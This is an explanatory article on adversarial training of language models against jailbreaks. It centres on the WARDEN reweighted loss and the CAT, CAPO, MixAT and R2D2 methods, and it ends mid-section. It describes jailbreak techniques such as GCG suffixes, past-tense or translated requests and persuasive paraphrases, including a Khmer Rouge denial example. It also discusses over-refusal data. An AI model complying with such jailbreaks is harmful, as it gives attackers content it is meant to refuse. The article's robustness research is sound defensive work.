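# Adversarial training of language models with a distributionally robust loss

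## What is adversarial training of a language model, and why might the average loss be the wrong target?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine learning model more reliable. Developers alter inputs so that the model fails on them, then train it to behave well on the altered inputs. Much of the early work was on image classifiers. Developers now use the method to make language models harder to misuse.

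Training needs a single number, the loss, to measure how badly the model does across many altered inputs. The usual choice is the average. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* that the average can underemphasise rare prompts on which the model fails badly. Their method, WARDEN (Worst-case Adversarial Reweighting via f-DivergENces), instead trains language models with a distributionally robust loss, which gives more weight to the inputs on which the model currently does worst.

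### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point in a high-dimensional space, and all later computation uses those numbers. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token and builds its answer one token at a time. After the main training run, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples to change its behaviour. One aim is to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so that it answers a request for bomb-making instructions with something like "Sorry, I can't do that."

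A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse to give. Some jailbreaks are near-gibberish strings found by automatic search, and others look ordinary. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model may resist an elaborate optimised string and still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language.

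The standard measure of this weakness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A judge, which may be a person, a text-matching rule or another language model, decides which answers are harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts requests rather than attacks. An attacker who tries fifty variants of one request and succeeds once may score a full success on that request.

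A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Researchers therefore also measure utility (how well the model still does ordinary tasks) and over-refusal (how often it refuses harmless requests). Adversarial training can cause over-refusal because it shows the model many examples whose correct answer is a refusal. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that an earlier adversarially trained model often refused benign requests. They test for this with 40 harmless queries, such as "Tell me a story", written in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones.

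Models that refuse more are not reliably safer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones, while the rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.8% and 0.16%. The audit compares finished models, so it doesn't show how either rate changes as developers train a single model harder against attacks. Any claim of improved robustness therefore needs both rates.

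### The min-max problem

The standard formulation of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers and traced the idea back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics. Carried over to n training prompts, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta \in T_\varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta)$$

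Here θ is the model's parameters, x_i is the i-th prompt, and δ is a perturbation of that prompt. The loss L is high when the model behaves badly. In Xhonneux and colleagues' version for language models, the prompt is a harmful request and the perturbation shifts the embeddings of its tokens. The set T_ε contains every perturbation that moves each token's embedding by at most ε, the perturbation budget.

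Training alternates between two steps:

- The inner search holds the model fixed and looks for the perturbation of each prompt that does the most damage.
- The outer step holds those perturbations fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the prompts.

For language models, the inner search usually tries to make one particular harmful answer more likely, whereas for image classifiers it pushes the model away from the correct label. Both searches approximate the true maximum by taking a limited number of steps along the gradient.

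The inner search on each prompt gives that prompt's per-sample adversarial loss. The aggregate is the rule that turns the n per-sample losses into one number. In the formula above, it is the plain average.

If training could bring every per-sample loss to zero, no permitted attack would work and the choice of aggregate would hardly matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) note in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* that minimising the average and minimising the maximum then have the same solutions, but that approximate solutions can differ greatly. Adversarial training produces approximate solutions. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under a strong attack, and with that many failures remaining, it matters which inputs they fall on.

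### Worst case within a prompt, worst case across prompts

"Worst case" can mean the most damaging perturbation of a single prompt, or the prompts on which the model does worst after the inner search has perturbed them all. Ordinary adversarial training targets the worst case within each prompt but averages the losses across prompts. WARDEN changes only how the losses are combined across prompts, and keeps the same inner search and perturbation budget.

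*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2023) describes the same split as two changes an imagined adversary may make to the training data. It may move each sample a short distance, and it may change how much each sample counts. Common adversarial training methods for images allow only the first change, so all samples keep equal weight. Birrell and Ebrahimi, who also co-wrote the WARDEN paper, allowed both.

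Both operations fall under distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set around the training data. The label "DRO" therefore doesn't tell the reader which operation a method uses. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) treats ordinary adversarial training as a special case of DRO in which the worst distribution comes from moving samples, whereas in WARDEN it comes from reweighting them.

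Reweighting has a compact form. Write ℓ_i(θ) for the per-sample adversarial loss of prompt i, and let the weights w_i be non-negative and sum to one:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w \in W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The aggregate loss is the average if the set W contains only the equal weights 1/n. If W contains all possible weights, the adversary puts all the weight on the hardest prompt and the aggregate becomes the maximum, which is the form Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler use. WARDEN lies between the two because it limits how far the weights can move from equal weights, measured by KL divergence.

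### A hundred prompts

Two models can have the same average loss even if only one of them gives harmful answers. In an invented example, both models face the same 100 perturbed prompts, and a model gives a harmful answer whenever its loss on a prompt is above 5. Model A has a loss of 1 on every prompt, so it refuses them all, though weakly. Model B has a loss of 0 on 95 prompts and 20 on the other five.

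| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 |
| Loss with half the weight on the hardest five | 1 | 10 |
| Maximum loss | 1 | 20 |
| Harmful answers out of 100 | 0 | 5 |

By the average the two models are equally good. Any aggregate that leans toward the hard prompts separates them.

Minimizing the average loss can also move a model from A toward B. Suppose an update to model A lowers the loss by 0.1 on 95 prompts and raises it by 1 on the other five. The average falls from 1 to 0.955, so the update counts as progress, even though the model has become weaker on those five prompts and they are now its weakest.

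For many uses of machine learning, this trade would be acceptable. A photo-sorting program that does slightly better on 95 images and worse on five has improved, because its users don't choose photos to defeat it. An attacker, however, chooses prompts for that purpose. Someone who tries the 100 prompts on model B in random order will find one that it fails to refuse after about 17 attempts on average, and can then reuse that prompt or share it, even though the model refuses the other 95.

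Real evaluations show a similar gap when we average over different attacks. Hu and colleagues tested a Llama-3-8B model trained with CAT, one of the adversarial training methods to which WARDEN has since been added. Four of their five attacks succeeded on between 0% and 13% of harmful requests. The fifth, which uses a second language model to write prompts that fit a harmful answer, succeeded on 88%. The mean success rate is 21%, but an attacker who can choose among the five attacks can succeed on 88% of requests.

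The example assumes that a lukewarm refusal always holds, which favours model A. Deployed models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If each of model A's refusals fails 2% of the time, an attacker who submits any one of the 100 prompts 50 times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Model B, with 95 firm refusals, is safer against that attacker.

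Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect in Llama 2 chat models. As they made sampling more random, the success rate of a single try stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose, because many prompts went from almost no chance of a harmful answer to a small one. The average again did not show this difference, and here extra weight on the hardest prompts would not have shown it either. When all the losses are equal, as in model A, every set of weights gives the same total. The argument for reweighting is therefore stronger when attackers search over many different prompts than when they repeat one.

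### Hard prompts may also be bad prompts

The obvious objection is that a prompt can have a high loss for reasons unrelated to danger. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler list sensitivity to outliers among the main reasons why practitioners prefer the average, because a single bad example can make the minimiser of the maximum loss meaningless. The average is also more convenient, since the gradient on a few randomly drawn examples is an unbiased estimate of the average's gradient but not of the maximum's. In small classification problems, *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017) shows that outliers can distort the result of minimising the maximum, while minimising the average can sacrifice samples close to the decision boundary. *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range* (2020) takes nearly the opposite approach to WARDEN and leaves the very largest losses out of training, on the grounds that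 they tend to belong to outliers.

Mislabelled prompts are a plausible source of such outliers in safety data. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. On any reasonable reading, answering these would not break the usage policies that the prompts were meant to violate. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of the policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. These were test prompts, so they are not direct evidence about the data used to train WARDEN. But if similar prompts were in a training set, a model that answered them helpfully would have a high loss on each. A loss that favours hard samples would then push the model hardest toward refusing them, and so directly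 toward over-refusal.

Hard samples may also be unrealistic. The inner search moves embeddings freely within the budget, so the perturbed prompt generally doesn't correspond to any sequence of tokens that a person could type. The highest loss in a batch might come from a real weakness or from a point in the embedding space that an attacker limited to text will never reach.

On the other side, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler consider data that mix typical and rare scenarios, and show conditions under which a model that correctly fits even a few rare examples also performs well on unseen rare cases. Their main analysis assumes clean data that some model in the class can fit perfectly. This assumption seems to be the main source of the disagreement. A rare but genuine jailbreak and a mislabelled prompt can produce the same high loss, and an aggregate computed only from the loss values cannot distinguish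 them.

Which kind dominates among the hardest prompts depends on the dataset and the attack, and can't be determined from the mathematics alone. Zhang and colleagues warn that reweighting can overemphasise a small set of high-loss samples, and that adversarial training can increase over-refusal. The experiments have to show whether giving the hard samples more weight lowers attack success, and how much usefulness the model loses as a result.

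## How are the perturbed prompts made and scored?

WARDEN reweights losses computed by another training method. This base method determines how the prompt is perturbed and how the model's response is scored, and therefore which prompts count as hard. Zhang and colleagues used three base methods: CAT, CAPO and MixAT. All three perturb embeddings, but they developed from an earlier method that worked on text.

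### R2D2 and the cost of searching through text

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains a model on harmful requests that end in an adversarial suffix. The suffixes come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG appends a string of tokens to a harmful request, then repeatedly swaps tokens in that string to make a target answer, such as "Sure, here is a guide", more likely. At each step, it uses gradients to propose about 500 swaps, runs the model on every one and keeps the best.

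Optimizing a single suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU, and adversarial training needs fresh attacks at every step because the model keeps changing. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the computation by keeping a pool of 180 attacked prompts throughout training. Each training step draws eight prompts from the pool, improves their suffixes with five steps of GCG against the current model, and updates the model on the result. Every 50 steps, the method resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. The run took 500 steps and 16 hours on eight A100s.

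R2D2 also introduced the three-part loss that CAT and MixAT adapt. A "toward" loss rewards the model for giving a fixed refusal, and an "away" loss penalises it for giving the harmful target answer. A third loss trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks that don't resemble GCG.

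### CAT: shifting embeddings instead of swapping tokens

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), from Xhonneux and colleagues, replaces the search over tokens with a search over embeddings. Tokens are discrete, so GCG has to try many candidates to find a good swap. Embeddings can change by any small amount, so a single gradient gives a direction for moving all of them at once.

Each training example has three parts: a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that". Write f_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The attack starts from the request's embeddings and repeats this step ten times:

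$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta+\eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows how a small change in each number would affect the log-probability of the harmful answer. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every number moves up or down by the same step η. The operation Π_ε then shrinks the shift of any token that has moved further than the perturbation budget ε, measured as straight-line (L2) distance. Xhonneux and colleagues set the budget relative to the average size of a model's token embeddings, using 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B.

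The budget applies to each token separately, so the attack can move four times as many vectors in a 40-token request as in a 10-token request. Long requests may score as harder for that reason alone.

Once the attack has found a perturbation, CAT scores the model on the perturbed prompt:

$$\ell_{\text{CAT}}=\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\ \underbrace{+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}$$

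The loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the harmful answer's probability to the refusal's. If the model under attack gives the harmful answer with probability 0.05 and the refusal with probability 0.2, the loss is about −1.4. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.01, the loss is about 3.4. In WARDEN's version of CAT, the loss determines how much weight a prompt receives.

The ratio is a rough measure of danger. A long answer has a lower total probability than a short one because its probability is the product of more factors. Unless the code averages the log-probabilities over tokens, a prompt with a short harmful target will tend to have a higher loss. The score also depends on how likely the refusal is, but the attack only tries to make the harmful answer more likely and doesn't separately try to make the refusal less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues considered running a second attack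 for the refusal but left it for later work because of the extra computation.

CAT adds a utility loss, −log f_θ(y | x), on ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. These prompts are not perturbed, and WARDEN leaves their loss as a plain average. The default settings give the toward and away terms a weight of 0.5 each and the utility loss a weight of 1. Training uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one, so a batch of 64 contains about eight harmful prompts. With these settings, WARDEN applied to CAT can therefore shift weight among only about eight losses at a time.

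### Why CAT needs cut-offs

The away term has no lower limit. If p is the probability of the harmful answer, log p decreases without bound as p approaches zero, so the model can always reduce its loss by making an already unlikely answer even less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues observed that this term tended to dominate training, and that models that minimized it too far stopped answering benign requests.

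R2D2's away loss, −log(1 − p), doesn't have this problem. Its slope with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so the pressure fades once the harmful answer becomes unlikely. The slope of CAT's away term is always 1. Xhonneux and colleagues nevertheless tried R2D2's version and could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. They kept the log p term and added a cut-off c to both the toward and away losses:

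$$C_c(u)=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } u\ge c\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,u & \text{if } u<c\end{cases}$$

Below the cut-off, the loss is almost flat, and the gradient shrinks to a thousandth. (The formula in the main text of their paper has the inequalities reversed, which would flatten the loss where the model still has most to learn. Their appendix describes clamping low values, which fits the purpose.) The usual cut-offs are 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss. For log-probabilities of whole answers, these correspond to a probability of about 61% for a refusal and about 0.7% for a harmful answer.

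The argument about averages depends on how the code applies the cut-offs. If it applies them to each prompt separately, a prompt that the model already handles well contributes almost nothing to the update. Training then concentrates on the other prompts, even though the loss is nominally an average, and WARDEN has less to add. If the code applies the cut-offs to the average over a batch, learning nearly stops for every prompt once that average passes the cut-off, including any on which the model still fails. The published formula fits both readings. Zhang and colleagues omit the cut-offs from their own formulas, although they state that they changed only the aggregate in the base methods.

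### CAPO: a target for the margin

Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) is the second method in Xhonneux and colleagues' paper. It uses the same embedding attack but scores the model by how far its preference for the refusal has moved since training began. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the original model. The margin h is:

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

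The current model receives the perturbed prompt and the original model receives the clean one. Xhonneux and colleagues found that, with a closely related loss, perturbing the original model's prompt too made training unstable. A positive margin means the current model favours the refusal more strongly on the perturbed prompt than the original model does on the clean prompt.

The per-sample loss is the squared distance between this margin and a target:

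$$\ell_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The constant β sets the target margin, which is 2 when β = 0.25, a common choice in the paper. To reach that margin, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's must be e², or about 7.4, times what it was in the original model.

This loss should have a positive sign, although both Xhonneux and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues print a minus sign in front of it. The minus sign is correct for an older method, direct preference optimisation, whose loss is −log σ(βh), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. That loss falls as the margin grows, so minimising it increases the margin. The squared loss used here comes from identity preference optimisation, a variant of direct preference optimisation that is less prone to overfitting. Minimising the negative of this squared loss would push the margin away from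 its target without limit.

CAPO uses no ordinary conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the comparison with the original model already helps keep the new model from refusing everything. The finite target also helps, because increasing the margin beyond it doesn't lower the loss. All 64 examples in a batch are harmful prompts, so WARDEN compares many more losses than it does with CAT.

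However, a high CAPO loss doesn't always mean that the model is vulnerable to a prompt. With a target of 2, the loss is 64 both at a margin of −6, where the attack has made the harmful answer far more likely, relative to a refusal, than it was originally, and at a margin of 10, where the model has become much firmer in its refusal than the target requires. WARDEN gives both prompts the same extra weight, but the update on the second weakens the refusal, which might reduce over-refusal but doesn't fix a vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of their highest-loss prompts had margins above the target.

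The attack is also no longer a worst case for these prompts. It always makes the harmful answer more likely, which lowers the margin. When the margin is above its target, lowering it brings it closer to the target and so reduces the loss.

A low CAPO loss can also mislead, because the margin measures how far the model has moved from the original, not how safe it is. Suppose the original model is about 148 times (e⁵) as likely to give the harmful answer as the refusal. With a target of 2, the loss reaches zero when the new model, under attack, is still about 20 times (e³) as likely to give the harmful answer. CAT would give the same prompt a loss of 3. The two methods can therefore rank prompts differently, so "the hardest samples" in WARDEN's experiments with CAPO may not be the hardest under CAT's loss.

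### MixAT: starting from a paraphrase

CAT and CAPO start their search from the plain wording of a harmful request, whereas a human attacker may reword the request entirely. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a Llama 3 model refused to write an article calling the Khmer Rouge's brutality a Western propaganda myth, even under an embedding attack. The model complied with a reworded version in which the user described elderly neighbours with good memories of the regime and asked for a thoughtful article about its complexities.

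MixAT moves the starting point of the embedding attack to paraphrases of this kind. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of request x, the perturbed prompt has the form

$$\hat x = x'+\delta,\qquad x'\in R(x),$$

with each token's shift again limited to ε. The paraphrases draw on 40 persuasion strategies, and generating them through a commercial language model costs less than a dollar per training run. By default, half of the training batches start from paraphrases and half from plain requests. The embedding attack still takes ten steps, with ε = 0.075, and the per-sample loss is the same log-ratio as in CAT.

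Dékány and colleagues compared this with a simpler mixture, which trains on unperturbed paraphrases in some batches and on perturbed plain requests in others. Applying the embedding attack to the paraphrases generally gave better protection, possibly because the combined attack moves prompts further from the original request. In one measurement of prompt similarity, paraphrases with an embedding shift were the least similar to the original.

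Adding an embedding attack can stop a working jailbreak from producing harmful text. In one example from Dékány and colleagues, another paraphrase of the Khmer Rouge request got the model to write the article, but when they added an embedding attack to it, the model produced a string of repeated words, mostly "the". One example doesn't show how often this happens, and the failure can't show up in the training loss, which depends only on the probabilities of two fixed answers.

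Dékány and colleagues describe choosing between paraphrased and plain prompts once for each batch, which also limits how WARDEN can weight them. WARDEN compares losses within a batch, so it can move extra weight from one paraphrased prompt to another, but not from plain prompts to paraphrased ones, even if the model does much worse on paraphrases overall.

A related approach, latent adversarial training, perturbs the activations in a model's hidden layers instead of its input embeddings.

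### What the base methods cost

Xhonneux and colleagues report that one batch update on a single A100 takes 3.2 seconds with CAT or CAPO and 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2. R2D2's batches are four times as large, so it takes about 120 times as long per example. The researchers also report that each attacked prompt needs 20 forward or backward passes through the model with CAT or CAPO and 2,570 with R2D2. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs about 166 million passes, 299 times as many as CAPO and about 708 times as many as CAT.

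The figure of 299 is probably too high. It is based on R2D2 training for 2,000 steps and attacking 32 prompts at each step, a batch size taken from the public code. Mazeika and colleagues report 500 steps and eight prompts per step in their paper. With those numbers in the same formula, R2D2 needs about 10.5 million passes, 19 times as many as CAPO and 45 times as many as CAT.

Actual running times suggest an even smaller gap. Dékány and colleagues list the cost of training Zephyr-7B with several methods, taking R2D2's running time from the original paper:

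| Method | Hardware | Time | Steps | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100s | 16 h | 2,000 | $192 |
| CAT | 2 A100s | 6 h 40 min | 760 | $20 |
| MixAT | 2 A100s | 4 h | 300 | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 1 H200 | 16 h | 300 | $80 |

By this count, R2D2 used 128 GPU-hours, about ten times as many as CAT's 13 or so. None of these ratios is exact, because the measurements come from different groups with different code. Continuous attacks clearly need much less compute, little enough that a research group can train dozens of models to compare different aggregates.

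MixAT takes less time to train than CAT only because it trains for fewer steps, each of which takes about 50% longer. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of MixAT's training mix raised the training time on one H200, a newer GPU, from about two hours to 16.

Training may need even less computation. Xhonneux and colleagues trained a small Gemma model using CAPO with one attack step instead of ten. This reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, but the one-step model's scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning fell slightly more. They tested each model on 40 harmful requests, so the ten-point difference amounts to four requests.

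### Does robustness to embedding shifts carry over to text?

An attacker limited to text can add new tokens to a request, as GCG does, while CAT only shifts the embeddings of tokens already there. A model could in principle refuse a harmful request under every shift within the budget and still comply when a suffix is added. The case for continuous training therefore depends on whether the protection carries over to added tokens, which has to be tested experimentally.

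CAPO fine-tunes a model to prefer refusals, but most of the resulting resistance to jailbreaks comes from perturbing the prompts. The best evidence is a test in which Xhonneux and colleagues trained two models with the same kind of preference loss on unperturbed prompts. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points for Gemma and rose by 2.5 points for Phi-3-Mini, a difference of one request out of 40 in each case. When training included the embedding attack that perturbs the prompts, the rate fell from 70% to 17.5% for Gemma and from 25% to zero for Phi-3-Mini.

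They also checked whether training had made the models' gradients uninformative. This is a common reason that defences appear stronger than they are, because gradient-based attacks then fail even though successful perturbations exist nearby. If that had happened here, the embedding attack should have struggled even with no limit on the size of its perturbations, but it broke every model they tested.

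Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but this is much weaker evidence. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the calculation used only four models, all of them versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. With four points, one extreme value can produce a high correlation, and the result doesn't show whether the relation holds for other models or for attacks written in ordinary language. On Mistral-7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded 77.5% of the time.

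### Theories of transfer

Some theoretical work tries to explain why training on one kind of attack protects against another. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that defending against adversarial suffixes of length M requires training only on suffixes whose length grows like √M. Their proof concerns a much simplified model, but they also ran GCG-based training on five real language models. Training on suffixes of 20 tokens reduced the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. Zhang and colleagues cite this work in support of continuous adversarial training. The results show that robustness can extend beyond the attacks seen in training, but Fu and colleagues trained only on text and did not study embedding attacks.

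Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, address embeddings directly. In their simplified setting, a prompt consists of N solved examples of a linear rule, followed by a question that follows the same rule. The model is one linear attention layer on top of an embedding matrix. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. The test then perturbs the raw inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ, which stands in for an attack through text. They prove that the expected error under this attack is at most

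$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The σ_i are the singular values of the learned embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The training budget ε is in the denominator, so for a given embedding matrix, a larger budget lowers the upper bound on the error. Fu and Wang give this as the reason CAT protects against text attacks.

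The explanation is incomplete, even leaving aside the differences between linear regression and a chatbot. The proof applies to a model that minimises a simpler upper bound on the training loss, since the loss itself has no convenient solution. The formula for that model's predictions shows that, if the embedding matrix stays fixed, a very large ε shrinks every prediction toward zero. A model that always answers zero is stable under attack but useless, much like a chatbot that refuses every request. Its remaining error fits within the O(1) term, so we can't use the bound to distinguish a model that has learned to be robust from one that ignores its input.

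The same bound led Fu and Wang to propose a new method, ER-CAT (embedding-regularised CAT). The bound is small when no singular value is very large or very small, so ER-CAT adds a penalty on their spread to the CAT loss:

$$\gamma\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

Here σ̄ is the average singular value and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments compared ER-CAT with CAT on six models. The measure of utility was how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older reference model, corrected for length.

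The results of ER-CAT compared with CAT are mixed. On Vicuna-7B, utility rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but the PAIR attack's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama-2-7B, utility fell by about two points and all six attacks became less successful. On Llama-3.1-8B, utility fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, and robustness did not consistently improve.

It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the improvements, because Fu and Wang lowered the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight on refusing harmful prompts could by itself make a model more useful and slightly less robust, which is the pattern on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. When they varied γ between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models, neither utility nor robustness followed a clear trend. They suggest that the optimiser's rescaling of gradients may hide the effect. Running ER-CAT without the penalty, with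 the weight still at 0.1, would separate the effects of the two changes.

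## What replaces the average, and how does the mathematics work?

WARDEN replaces the average loss with the largest weighted average loss possible when the weights stay within a limited distance of being equal. There are infinitely many allowed weightings, but finding the worst one reduces to a formula with one unknown number, which a reader can derive in a few lines and check by hand.

The running example is a set of four perturbed prompts with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.8. Their average loss is 1.0 and their maximum is 2.8.

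### The objective

As before, ℓ_i is the per-sample adversarial loss of prompt i. Let P be the distribution that gives each of the n prompts the weight 1/n, and let Q be any distribution over the same prompts, with weights w_i. The KL divergence of Q from P is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\log(n\,w_i),$$

with natural logarithms. It is zero when all the weights are equal. Its largest possible value is log n, when one prompt has all the weight. For four prompts that is about 1.39.

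Zhang and colleagues train the model to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r}\ \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

The KL radius r is a hard limit on how far the weights may move, and the distributions within that limit form the ambiguity set. The soft penalty κ is a small positive constant that charges the adversary for moving the weights at all, even inside the limit. (Zhang and colleagues write ε for the radius, but ε already stands for the perturbation budget.)

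A radius of 0.1, the most common value in their settings, lets the adversary put at most about 46% of the weight on one of four prompts. The effect depends on the number of prompts. In a batch of eight harmful prompts, roughly what CAT uses, one prompt can get up to 29% of the weight, a little over twice its equal share. In a batch of 64, as in CAPO, one prompt can get almost 10%, about six times its equal share.

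In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace objectives of this kind to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Statisticians usually use an ambiguity set because their data are a finite sample, which may differ from the true distribution. If the set's radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, the worst-case expected loss can serve as an upper confidence bound on the true expected loss.

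That reasoning doesn't transfer well to jailbreaks. If an attacker finds one working prompt among 64 and uses only that one, the KL divergence of the attacker's weights from equal weights is log 64, or about 4.2. This is far outside a radius of 0.1, so the adversary in the formula is much weaker than a real one. The radius r is better understood as a setting for how strongly training should favour the hard prompts than as an estimate of what attackers will do.

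### Reducing the search to one number

Hold the model fixed for now, so that the losses are just n numbers. The derivation has three steps, and the first turns the hard limit into a price. Take any number λ ≥ 0 and any Q in the ambiguity set. Since r − KL(Q‖P) is then at least zero, adding λ times this quantity can't lower the objective:

$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\ \le\ \lambda r+\sum_i w_i\ell_i-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P),\qquad \tau=\lambda+\kappa.$$

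The right-hand side is the Lagrangian of the problem. The dual variable λ is the penalty per unit of divergence that comes from the limit, and the temperature τ is the total penalty per unit, including the soft penalty. Letting Q range over all distributions cannot lower the maximum of the right-hand side, so for every λ that maximum is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The second step finds the maximum, using a result known as the Gibbs variational formula. Define

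$$M=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\ell_j/\tau},\qquad w_i^{*}=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{nM}.$$

The numbers w_i* are positive and sum to one, so they are the weights of a distribution, which we can call Q*. Taking logarithms gives ℓ_i = τ log M + τ log(n w_i*). Putting this in place of ℓ_i, and using the fact that the w_i sum to one, yields

$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\tau\log M-\tau\sum_i w_i\log\frac{w_i}{w_i^{*}}.$$

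The last sum is the KL divergence of Q from Q*, which is never negative and is zero only when Q equals Q*. The maximum is therefore τ log M, attained when the weights are proportional to exp(ℓ_i/τ).

The third step chooses the lowest of these upper bounds. That gives the loss that WARDEN uses in place of the average:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big\{\lambda r+\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big)\Big\},\qquad \tau=\lambda+\kappa.$$

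The lowest bound is also exact. Differentiating the expression in braces with respect to λ gives r − KL(Q*‖P), and this derivative never decreases as λ grows. If the minimum lies at a positive λ, the derivative is zero there, so Q* uses up the radius exactly and the term added in the first step was zero. If the minimum lies at λ = 0, the added term was zero anyway, and Q* is inside the limit. In both cases Q* belongs to the ambiguity set and reaches the bound. Zhang and colleagues prove the equality with a standard theorem of convex optimisation, which requires only that some distribution satisfy the limit with room to spare. Equal weights do. (One formula in their appendix has a plus sign in front of the KL penalty. The main text has the minus sign, and the proof needs it.)

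### The four losses, step by step

If κ is negligible, τ and λ are almost equal. With r = 0.1, the weights then reach the limit set by r at a temperature of about 2.60. The four exponentials exp(ℓ_i/τ) are then about 1.08, 1.17, 1.26 and 2.94, which sum to 6.44. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 17%, 18%, 20% and 46%.

The weighted sum of the four losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.50. In the dual formula, the mean of the exponentials, M, is 1.61, so τ log M is about 1.24, and adding λr = 0.26 also gives 1.50.

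Other temperatures give other weights:

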